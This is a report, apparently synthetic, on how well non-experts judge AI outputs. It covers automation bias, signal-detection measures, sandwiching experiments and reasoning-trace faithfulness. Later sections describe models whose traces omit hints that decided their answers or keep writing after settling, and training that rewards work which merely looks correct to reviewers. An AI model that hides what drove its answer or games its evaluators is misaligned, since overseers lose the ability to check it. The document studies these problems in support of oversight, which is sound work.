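# Interfaces that help non-experts evaluate complex AI outputs

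## Why people misjudge AI work they cannot fully check

People who use AI systems decide many times a day whether to accept an answer, a research report, a block of code, or an action that an AI agent proposes to take on a computer. These people, called evaluators in this report, often could not have produced the work themselves and cannot check all of it. Designers and researchers have therefore tried adding aids to the output, such as explanations, sources, confidence scores and arguments for the opposite answer. Researchers have repeatedly studied whether these aids help evaluators tell right outputs from wrong ones or only make evaluators more willing to accept outputs.

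Suppose a man who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks a chatbot whether he can also take a common painkiller for his back. The chatbot answers that short-term use is fine and cites two journal articles. He has no medical training, so he does not know whether a trial on healthy thirty-year-olds applies to him. Reading both articles properly would take an evening, and one is behind a paywall. How well his kidneys work may matter most, but he has not seen the lab results and the chatbot was not given them.

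He lacks knowledge, time and access to the facts, and an aid that helps with one may not help with the others. A quoted sentence from the article would save him time, but it would not teach him how to interpret a trial, and rewording the answer would not supply his kidney results. A kidney specialist who has to approve forty such answers before lunch knows what to look for but doesn't have time to check them.

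The judgment matters to the man with the bad back because he will act on it. Developers also collect many such judgments by asking people to rate a model's answers. They then train the model towards the answers that rate well, so training can reward errors that raters reliably miss. Safety testers, too, rely on people to say whether a model behaved acceptably. Scalable oversight is the field that deals with this problem when the model outperforms its judges at the task. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes the field as the design of protocols that let a weaker judge reliably supervise a stronger system. The paper also points out that someone whom a company pays to evaluate a model may well assume that the model is very competent, since otherwise the company would have little reason to pay for the evaluation.

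The volume of AI work also makes it harder to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a target of doubling output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the monthly number of pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they go in) rose from 21.2 to 44.3 per active developer. Total volume tripled while the pool of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

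The company did not have to reverse a larger share of its changes afterwards. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it shows little more than that, because the share of reversed changes misses defects that surface slowly or that nobody traces back. The company is not an isolated case. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that human review becomes rarer as signs of automation increase. About 80% of pull requests without traces of AI had a formal review by a second person. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces, though that gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor. Among the contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the rate dropped below 30%, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic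 tools were in use.

### Biases that an AI answer sets off

Evaluators who lack knowledge or time could wrongly accept an AI's answer or wrongly reject it. But psychologists have found several consistent tendencies that mostly lead people to accept a machine's answer once they see that it is well written.

Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to neglect contrary information. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the experiment that established it. Eighty students operated a simple flight simulator, using a joystick to keep a symbol on target while watching gauges and a map for 100 events that called for a button press. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events,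 and the aided students missed 2.44 of them on average, against 0.18 for students who had only the instruments. On six other events, the aid recommended a response that the instruments contradicted. Students followed it 3.92 times on average, and only one never did.

They did this even though they thought the aid was only about 82% reliable, when it was really 94%. Over all 100 events, the aided group did better, averaging 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for the unaided group. But the aid also led people to make mistakes that unaided people hardly ever made. Evaluators who use AI systems now face roughly the same tradeoff.

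Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour information that fits what one already believes. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples, which he marked as fitting or not. The rule was simply that the numbers increase. A student who guessed that the numbers go up by two and proposed 8, 10, 12 would be told that it fits, but it fits both rules. Proposing 1, 2, 10 would have shown that the guess was wrong, because it fits only the real rule. Only six students were right the first time they announced a rule. They had tried eight triples on average, many of which their current guess ruled out, compared with fewer than four for students whose first rule was wrong. The blood-pressure patient who types "painkiller safe with blood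 pressure tablets" into a search engine is likewise looking for information that fits what they already believe.

Anchoring pulls people's numerical estimates toward a number they have just seen, even if they had no prior belief about the answer. In a classic experiment, experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of each person, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number that came up, and then asked for an exact estimate. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65. Everyone could see that the number was arbitrary, and paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. An AI's estimate of a project's cost or a patient's risk is much more credible than a number from a wheel, so an evaluator has more reason to stay near it, even when it is wrong.

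Ease of reading also affects belief. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999), 229 students judged 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B". Some appeared in strong blue or red on a white screen, others in paler or less legible colours. Students more often judged a statement true when its colour was easy to read. The effect is small (d = 0.13, or about an eighth of a standard deviation), roughly a quarter the size of the effect of having encountered a statement before. Still, language models write clear prose whether or not the facts are right, so clarity is a poor guide to accuracy. This problem is separate from the effects of length and polish on ratings.

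The last of these tendencies is that evaluators overestimate their own understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts a 2002 experiment in which Rozenblit and Keil described this "illusion of explanatory depth". People rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers, then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them and rated themselves again, this time lower. They overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capitals, film plots or recipes. This is a particular problem for AI explanations, which often describe mechanisms. A patient can read a clear paragraph on how two drugs interact and feel that he has followed it without trying to reproduce a step. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that easy access to search engines and AI answers may strengthen the illusion, because people count whatever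 they can easily look up as something they know. This prediction is plausible but has not yet been confirmed by measurement.

### When a check is worth the effort

Not all neglect is bias. Checking costs effort, and an evaluator who checked everything would gain little from having the AI. A simple way to put the choice is that a check pays when

perceived chance of an error × chance of finding it × value of catching it > cost of checking.

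Suppose an evaluator thinks one answer in ten is wrong, expects a check to catch half of the mistakes, and gains $1 for each one caught. Checking an answer is then worth an average of 10% × 50% × $1, or 5 cents. At $12 an hour, a typical rate for online experiments, 5 cents pays for 15 seconds of work. A one-minute check costs 20 cents, so the evaluator is better off skipping it.

If the model improves until one answer in a hundred is wrong, the same check is worth half a cent, or a second and a half of attention. People will then check less, and by this arithmetic they will be right to, but the remaining errors will go almost entirely unchecked. The formula also uses the check's value to the evaluator, and a rater paid by the item loses little when a bad answer gets through, however much it harms the person who later relies on it.

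The shortages in the opening case affect different parts of the formula. Lack of time increases the burden of checking. Lack of knowledge or access lowers the chance of finding the error, and if that chance is close to zero, checking is not worthwhile however high the stakes. The biases distort people's estimates. A fluent answer makes an error seem less likely, and the illusion of explanatory depth makes people feel that a quick read would have found one. The formula leaves out the harm from false alarms and the option of doing the task oneself, and it is mainly useful for showing where an aid could help.

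*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies, with 731 participants, that tested this kind of reasoning. The studies focused on overreliance, which means accepting a wrong AI output. Earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations did not reduce overreliance or made it worse, and many researchers attributed this to fixed habits of mind. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected instead that checking the explanations in those experiments had taken people about as much effort as doing the task.

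Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to people's accuracy alone. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's proposed route drawn on the maze. In small and medium mazes (10 × 10 and 25 × 25 squares), the drawn route made no detectable difference to overreliance. In large mazes (50 × 50), which are tedious to solve alone, it reduced overreliance. When the researchers replaced the drawing with a written list of moves ("left, up, right"), the benefit disappeared, although the list held the same information. In an exploratory study, they made errors easier to see by colouring the route blue from the point where it went through a wall. Nobody in that condition accepted a wrong answer, but it included only 15 people.

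Higher pay also reduced overreliance in the fourth study, where each participant earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. Payment had not reduced the wheel of fortune's influence. The results probably differ because extra effort reliably solves a maze, whereas concentrating harder doesn't tell a person how many African countries belong to the United Nations.

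These conditions favor explanations. Anyone can read a maze, so the participants knew enough to check the AI's answers and were limited only by time and patience. The researchers also made every wrong route pass through a wall, so every error was visible. When a chatbot misreads a drug trial, the error may not be visible in its answer.

### What an explanation has to make possible

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. For a single decision, it matters much less whether the explanation truthfully describes how the AI arrived at the answer. They compare explanations that make verification possible to a class of computer science problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. For example, a person can easily check a proposed route through a maze,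 or confirm Albert Einstein's birthplace from a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia.

Most explanations in the research literature instead showed which features of a case had most influenced the AI's prediction. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that opens with praise and ends in disgust. The AI classifies the review as positive and highlights the warm phrases near the top. The highlights show what influenced the AI and look reassuring, but a reader still has to read the review to find out that the AI is wrong. Conversely, an AI can reach a right answer by a bad argument, and an evaluator who spots the flaw may then reject the answer, an error called underreliance.

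Fok and Weld look for complementarity, which means that a person and an AI together judge better than either does alone. They listed 29 experimental tasks from earlier papers and judged that in 24 of them, the AI's explanation did not let people verify its answer. In 21 of those 24, the person and AI together failed to beat the better of the two alone. The other three showed complementarity, but the pair did equally well when the person saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, without the explanation. All five tasks where the explanation did allow verification showed complementarity.

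The table is striking, but Fok and Weld drew it up knowing the results, and "allows verification" can be interpreted loosely. One of the five successes is an experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people questioned a chatbot about hard exam questions. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on the questions of factual knowledge, people who went beyond one exchange with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly. This suggests a simpler strategy than verification, in which people answer when they know the answer and defer to the chatbot when they don't. That strategy produces complementarity only while people know things that the model does not.

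Fok and Weld also say that verification comes in degrees and can work in one direction only. If a drawn route goes through a wall, people can tell that the route is bad, but they can't tell whether the maze has a way out. One route would hardly help people judge which of three exits is nearest, and Fok and Weld conjecture that they would need to see the best route to each exit. The patient's question resembles this harder problem. A quotation can verify that a trial reported no harm from the painkiller, but he would also need to know whether the answer leaves out trials that did report harm, and whether any of those apply to him.

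### Do people and AI judge better together?

Complementarity, where people and AI together outperform either alone, is uncommon. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two combined. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, in standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

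The average hides a large split. Where people were better than the AI, combining them brought a gain over both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, it brought a loss (g = −0.54). Two tasks from a single earlier experiment, with the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy, illustrate this:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
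| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that the better people are at a task, the better they are at knowing when to overrule the AI. In the hotel task, participants would have scored 73% if they had accepted every AI verdict without checking it, four percentage points more than they scored using their own judgment.

Results also depended on the type of task. There were losses when the task was to choose among set options (g = −0.27), as most judging of AI output requires. When the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, there was a small gain (g = 0.19). That gain was not significantly different from zero, but it was significantly different from the result for decisions. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

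These experiments are old by the field's standards. The newest appeared in mid-2023, and most used conventional predictive software rather than generative models. Recchia and colleagues note that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect, so the loss may already have been fading. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI only, using AI agents to find and extract data from 420 papers. Human-AI combinations again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone and could inform the second figure. The analysis covered only peer-reviewed papers, so the models tested are still some way behind current ones. As models improve, they outperform people on more tasks, and the losses in the 2024 data came from tasks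 where the AI was stronger.

One result did change in the newer studies, where people improved more over their unaided performance when the AI gave an explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues call such comparisons exploratory, and this one cannot show that the explanations helped anyone check the AI's answers. If the AI is better than people at the task, explanations that only persuaded them to accept every answer would produce the same improvement.

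## How to measure whether an aid improves judgment

To find out whether an aid helps people judge or only persuades them, experimenters have to show them both right and wrong outputs and count how often they accept each kind. Many studies have reported how much people trusted the AI, how often they agreed with it, or how many of their final answers were correct. Each of these measures can go up while people get no better at noticing mistakes.

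### Trust, agreement and accuracy

People's trust in an AI is only loosely related to how often they follow its advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between self-reported reliance on an AI and how often people followed its recommendations, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who used the AI's explanations tended to report more reliance, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to report less. A designer who went by the ratings would favour the explanations without knowing whether they improved decisions.

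Agreement rates record behaviour, but they count accepting a wrong answer the same as accepting a right one. They also include agreement that the AI didn't cause, such as when a doctor would have made the same diagnosis without it. Some researchers therefore ask people to answer before seeing the AI's answer, then count how often they switch to it. This excludes coincidental agreement, but it doesn't distinguish switches to right answers from switches to wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, which means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Eight reported agreement, eight reported switching, and 16 reported the accuracy of people's final decisions, which was the most common measure.

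Accuracy penalises accepted mistakes, but it also depends heavily on how often the AI is right. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out that a weak judge who believes everything a mostly truthful AI says would score better than one who uses any oversight method, even though believing everything involves no oversight. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a sample of school maths problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time.

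Splitting the results by whether the AI was right helps show whether an aid improves judgment. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy well above the unaided level on 46 questions the AI had answered correctly, but made no meaningful difference on 76 it had answered incorrectly. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the paper found no evidence that explanations helped anyone tell right advice from wrong. The higher score may only reflect a greater willingness to follow the AI.

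### Acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs

Let H be the share of right outputs that an evaluator accepts, and F the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator accepts. F then measures overreliance, and 1 − H measures underreliance. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, turns these rates into a measure of discernment and a measure of leniency:

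d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) ≈ 1. The theory assumes that each output gives the evaluator some impression of how sound it is, and that the evaluator accepts it if that impression is above a personal cutoff. Discrimination, or d′, is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong outputs give. It is zero for someone who accepts both equally often. The criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff, and a negative value means the evaluator leans towards accepting outputs, right or wrong.

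Suppose an evaluator accepts 75% of right outputs and 55% of wrong ones. These are close to the rates that Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recorded among people who read a model's reasoning before judging its answers. Then d′ = 0.67 − 0.13, or about 0.55 before rounding, and c is about −0.40. If the AI is right with probability p, the evaluator's accuracy is

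accuracy = pH + (1 − p)(1 − F).

This gives 60% when the AI is right half the time and 72% when it is right 90% of the time. The table compares this evaluator with how they might do with two invented aids. The persuasive aid makes the evaluator accept more outputs, both right and wrong, while the error-exposing aid only makes them accept fewer wrong ones.

| | H | F | d′ | c | Accuracy at p = 0.5 | Accuracy at p = 0.9 |
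|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.55 | −0.40 | 60% | 72% |
| Persuasive aid | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.54 | −1.01 | 57% | 83% |
| Error-exposing aid | 0.75 | 0.35 | 1.06 | −0.14 | 70% | 74% |

When the AI is right 90% of the time, the persuasive aid raises evaluators' accuracy by 11 percentage points and the error-exposing aid raises it by only 2, so an experimenter who looked at accuracy alone would pick the wrong aid. When the AI is right half the time, the persuasive aid lowers accuracy, and the error-exposing aid's accuracy gain reflects its real benefit. Only d′, which measures how well evaluators distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones, ranks the aids the same way in both cases.

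This measure is noisy. An evaluator who accepts all four correct outputs in a short test has H = 1, and z(1) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the usual correction, which adds half an acceptance to the count and one to the number of items, so 4 out of 4 becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 0.9. Even with 100 judgments of wrong outputs, chance can move F by ten percentage points, which is half the difference in F between the evaluator with no aid and the one with the error-exposing aid.

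Palod and colleagues use a different summary, the false-trust rate, which is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong:

false trust = (1 − p)F / [pH + (1 − p)F].

This measure matters most to a person who acts on accepted answers. But it is a poor way to compare aids across experiments because it varies with p. For the unaided evaluator in the table, it is 42% when half the outputs are wrong and 7.5% when a tenth are. People can also minimise false trust by rejecting everything, as Palod and colleagues note.

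### When accepting everything does better

Someone who accepts every output unread is right as often as the AI is. This deferral baseline is 90% in the last column of the table, and none of the three evaluators reaches it. Similarly, in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who tried to detect deception with the help of a model that was right 90% of the time were right 76% of the time.

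Each wrong output that an evaluator rejects is a gain over the baseline, and each right output rejected is a loss. The gains and losses balance when

(1 − p)(1 − F) = p(1 − H), so p = (1 − F) / [(1 − F) + (1 − H)].

With H = 0.75 and F = 0.55, the break-even point is 0.45 / 0.70, or about 0.64. Once the AI is right more than 64% of the time, this evaluator would do better by accepting everything. The error-exposing aid nearly doubles d′ but raises the break-even point only to 72%.

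Checking can still be worthwhile when an AI is right more often than that, because the calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, and they seldom are. For the man with high blood pressure, an unnecessary call to a pharmacist does far less harm than a damaged kidney. At p = 0.9, the unaided evaluator rejects five right outputs for every wrong one, so the evaluator's judgments beat the baseline if accepting a wrong output does more than five times as much harm as rejecting a right one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* accordingly defines overreliance as a criterion for accepting outputs that is too lenient for the stakes. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people with an ideally rational decision-maker facing the same task. It separates the losses due to following the AI too much or too little from those due to not telling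 cases apart.

The baseline also takes p as known. For a new model or a new kind of task, nobody knows p until somebody has checked.

An evaluator whose verdicts are worse than the baseline can still help decide which outputs an expert should review. Out of 1,000 outputs from an AI that is right 90% of the time, the unaided evaluator rejects 270, and 45 of those outputs are wrong. That is an error rate of about 17%, compared with 10% overall. If experts reviewed those 270 and corrected every error, the final accuracy would be 94.5%. If they reviewed 270 outputs chosen at random, they would find only 27 errors and reach 92.7%. This benefit depends on a rejection leading to a review rather than simply overturning the AI's answer.

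### First answers and stated probabilities

H and F don't show whether an evaluator who accepted a right answer would have reached it without the AI. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed two measures for experiments in which people answer once before seeing the AI's advice and once after. Relative AI reliance is how often people end up right when their first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people stay right when their first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong.

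Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions before seeing the AI's answers and gets 60 right. The AI is right on 30 of the 40 that the person got wrong, and wrong on 12 of the 60 that the person got right. If the person switches to the AI's answer on 18 of the 30, relative AI reliance is 60%. If the person keeps the original answer on 9 of the 12, relative self-reliance is 75%. Both measures leave out the other 58 questions, where the person and the AI agreed from the start. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, it is impossible to tell from those questions whether the person relied on the AI or would have given the same answer anyway.

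The two measures can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations based on example cases led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features, but to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. A persuasive aid would have this effect. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) explicitly connects the measures to signal detection. Among cases where the person first disagreed with the AI, it treats acceptance of right advice as H and acceptance of wrong advice as F. On yes-or-no questions, H equals relative AI reliance and F equals one minus relative self-reliance, so the person in the example has a d′ of about 0.93.

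The method works only if people can give an answer before seeing the advice, which is an odd requirement when they are reviewing a research report or a block of code. Committing to that answer may also change how they treat the advice.

In other experiments, evaluators give a probability that the output is right. The Brier score is the average squared difference between that probability and the outcome, where a right output counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score rewards both calibration, the match between stated confidence and the actual share of correct answers, and discrimination, the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, so a good score can hide poor discrimination. If an AI is right 90% of the time, an evaluator who says 90% for every output without reading any scores 0.09. An evaluator who says 60% for every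 right output and 40% for every wrong one scores a worse 0.16, despite separating them perfectly. Similarly, in an experiment by Recchia and colleagues, the group with the better Brier score was no more accurate than the other group, but deferred more confidently to a chatbot that was usually right.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a measure that avoids this problem. They have an AI argue for the true answer and separately for the false one, then compare how strongly the judge believes it in each case. If the judge gives the AI's answer a probability of 0.8 when it is true and 0.6 when it is false, the "agent score difference" is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. A judge who believes everything scores zero. The measure suits research on training because it shows how much more reward an AI would earn by telling the truth. It assumes that a model instructed to argue for a falsehood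 behaves like one that is actually deceiving its judge.

### Testing non-experts against expert answers

All these measures require someone to know which outputs are right. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a method called sandwiching that meets this requirement. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts work with the model but without expert help, and researchers use the experts' answers only to score the result. This puts the non-experts in the position everyone would be in with a model that surpassed all experts, except that experts can still catch their mistakes.

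In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version with a chatbot that is now very old. Participants answered four-choice exam questions on specialised subjects, and questions about 5,000-word stories that they had five minutes to consult.

| | People alone | Model alone | Model with best prompting | People with model | Published expert estimate |
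|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 57% | 57% | 66% | 75% | 90% |
| Timed story questions | 49% | 59% | 67% | 77% | 94% |

People with the model clearly beat the deferral baseline, an encouraging result at the time. But each task had only five participants, and the analysis excluded the best participant in each task, who had scored 84% and 89% without the model and so hardly counted as non-experts. The interface also revealed the correct answer after every question, feedback that someone supervising a superhuman model could not expect to have. People also became overconfident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% without the model to 80% with it, and when their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

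Recchia and colleagues' reanalysis, mentioned earlier, suggests that people may have answered the exam questions they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest. Participants who got a question right had sent the chatbot an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. In the team's replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. This correlation alone doesn't prove that people used this strategy, since they would probably ask more about harder questions whatever their approach.

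A rough calculation makes their reading more plausible. If people scored 57% alone by knowing some answers and guessing the rest, they knew about 43% of them. If they had kept those answers and copied the model on the rest, and the model had been right on 57% of those too, they would have scored 76%, close to their actual 75%. This assumes that people know exactly what they know and that the model does no worse on questions that stump them, but it shows that they could have made this gain without checking the model's answers. On the story questions, the same calculation gives 72%, five points below the actual score. Participants could check answers there by asking the chatbot for a quotation and looking for it in the story, although Recchia and colleagues found no link between messages and accuracy on those questions. With four people per task, the five-point difference is weak evidence,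 but it fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification.

### How the design of a test affects its result

Palod and colleagues made half of their AI's answers wrong, because every aid would appear to work with a nearly perfect AI. This gives a good estimate of F in the test, but F may be different where mistakes are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people missed targets more often and raised fewer false alarms when targets were rarer. In one condition where 10% of items were targets, individuals missed more than half of them, and pooling several people's judgments did not reduce the misses, since a majority vote repeats whatever mistake most people make. The table of invented aids above keeps H and F fixed as p changes, but real evaluators would probably accept a larger share of both right and wrong answers at p = 0.9, which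 would bring them closer to the deferral baseline and let more errors through.

It also matters whether the errors are planted or natural. An experimenter who plants errors knows where they all are and controls how many there are. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's assessments of teaching videos and disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs, which implies a d′ of about 1.1. But they revised their own ratings only slightly more often when the AI was wrong (21%) than when it was right (17%). A test that asks people whether an output is correct can therefore give a more favourable result than one that records what they do next. Natural errors may also be harder to find than planted ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback pushes models to produce work that looks correct to human judges, so the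 remaining mistakes will tend to be ones reviewers miss. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but it is a good reason to treat detection rates for planted errors as optimistic.

If evaluators can solve the task themselves, a high d′ may reflect their knowledge instead of the aid. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) dealt with this by testing questions beforehand to find ones that people answered with low accuracy and little confidence. Palod and colleagues gave hard science and maths problems to people with a high-school education, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to find the answer. An experiment on complete novices could underestimate the aid, because they may not understand an explanation that would help someone slightly better informed.

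Access to the web changes the score an aid has to beat. Bowman and colleagues didn't let participants search the web, but Recchia and colleagues did, and a group of ten people who only searched the web scored 73%, about the same as people who also saw the AI's answer.

Pay affects participants' effort, as the maze experiments showed, and also their criterion for accepting an answer. Palod and colleagues paid 25 cents for each correct judgment, so participants lost the same amount whether they accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. A hospital would be unlikely to weigh those two errors equally.

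The comparison group can also make an aid look better than it is. Experiments on debate between AIs have often compared it with a single AI adviser that must argue for the wrong answer half the time. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object that beating this adviser shows little more than that people judge better when they hear both sides than when they often hear only the wrong one.

Most of this evidence comes from lay people making simple choices. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and seven used a simulated AI. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that the usual measures fail for long conversations and for outputs that are only partly right. They suggest recording which components of an output people accept. An experimenter could then compute H and F claim by claim. This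 would still miss omissions, such as a drug trial the chatbot never mentioned, because the evaluator has no claim to accept or reject.

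## Explanations and reasoning traces

An explanation is the easiest aid for an AI system to offer, because a language model can write one for any answer, right or wrong. When the chatbot tells the man with high blood pressure that his painkiller is safe, it could have produced the accompanying explanation in several ways, and he would have trouble telling which.

The explanation that an interface shows with an answer could be a reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes before its answer. Traces can run to pages, with false starts and repeated checks. The explanation could also be a summary of the trace, usually written by a second model, or a post-hoc explanation, which is a justification written after the answer. The model that writes a post-hoc explanation may not be the one that answered, and may never have seen the trace.

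Users of commercial models mostly see summaries of the reasoning, if they see any of it. Anthropic tells developers that the visible text is "never the raw chain of thought", and many of its models return no reasoning text by default. According to Anthropic's *extended thinking* guide, a different model writes the summary. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says the company's hosted models do not offer the raw text for now, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes an encrypted record of the reasoning with an optional summary.

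Summarising a reasoning trace can add mistakes. Palod and colleagues give an example in which a model has to integrate x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. The trace correctly describes the limits as symmetric around zero, but the summary, written by GPT-4o-mini, describes the function itself as symmetric. That is false, because 1 + eˣ takes different values at x and −x. The final answer is still right, so a careful reader of the summary might reject it because of a mistake that the model solving the problem never made.

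### Why the text may not show how the answer came about

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace faithful when it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on to reach its answer. A trace is valid if its steps really lead to the answer, and it can have either property without the other. A model might rely on a bad argument and write it out exactly, or it might get the answer from a clue in the question and then write a textbook derivation of it.

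Reinforcement learning rewards reasoning traces that help a model reach correct answers, but it does not require those traces to be valid derivations (*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, 2026). *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) takes a strict definition of faithfulness from earlier work, which requires sound procedure, causal relevance and completeness. Current traces often fail to meet all three requirements.

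Researchers usually test faithfulness by planting a hint in the question, such as a remark that the user favours option B. If the model's answer changes to B and the trace never mentions the hint, the trace has left out something that decided the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two papers, from 2023 and 2025, that found models often omit such hints. Other researchers alter the trace to see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments that cut traces short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased them. If the answer stays the same after all of these changes, it probably did not depend much on the trace.

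A reasoning trace can also mislead readers about when the model chose its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) estimated when nine open-weight models had internally settled on an answer and compared that with when the answer appeared in the trace. The two points often didn't match, most commonly because the model kept writing after it had settled. Readers can mistake this later text for a careful weighing of options.

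Traces still have some value as evidence. *Lie to Me* cites a comparison, limited to one kind of hint, in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* adds that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the written steps to solve the problem. A model can't have relied on a post-hoc explanation in this way, because it writes the explanation after the answer.

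People may also misread a faithful trace. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) took traces that two models had written for problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths word problems. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as influential. Eighty graduates then answered 50 questions each, trying to pick the influential sentence out of four. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Spending longer on a question didn't help. When at least half of them chose the same sentence, they were right only about 40% of the time.

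In one question, the sentence that influenced "Each sprint is 60 meters" was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", not the earlier sentence that gave the sprint length. The model could do without that earlier sentence because the problem itself also gave the length. The experiment measured which sentences influence what the model writes next, and a sentence can do that without affecting the final answer. Still, readers who think they can tell from a trace which sentence led to which are mostly wrong.

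How much it matters that a reasoning trace faithfully shows how the model reached its answer depends on what the evaluator has to judge. It matters little to a patient with high blood pressure if, as Fok and Weld argue, he mainly needs an argument he can check. But a safety tester judging the model's conduct needs to know what produced the answer. Faithfulness also matters to people who can't follow the argument and look instead for signs of care, such as "wait, let me check that". If the model had already settled on its answer by then, those signs are weak evidence that the answer is right.

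### Explanations of problems that readers cannot solve

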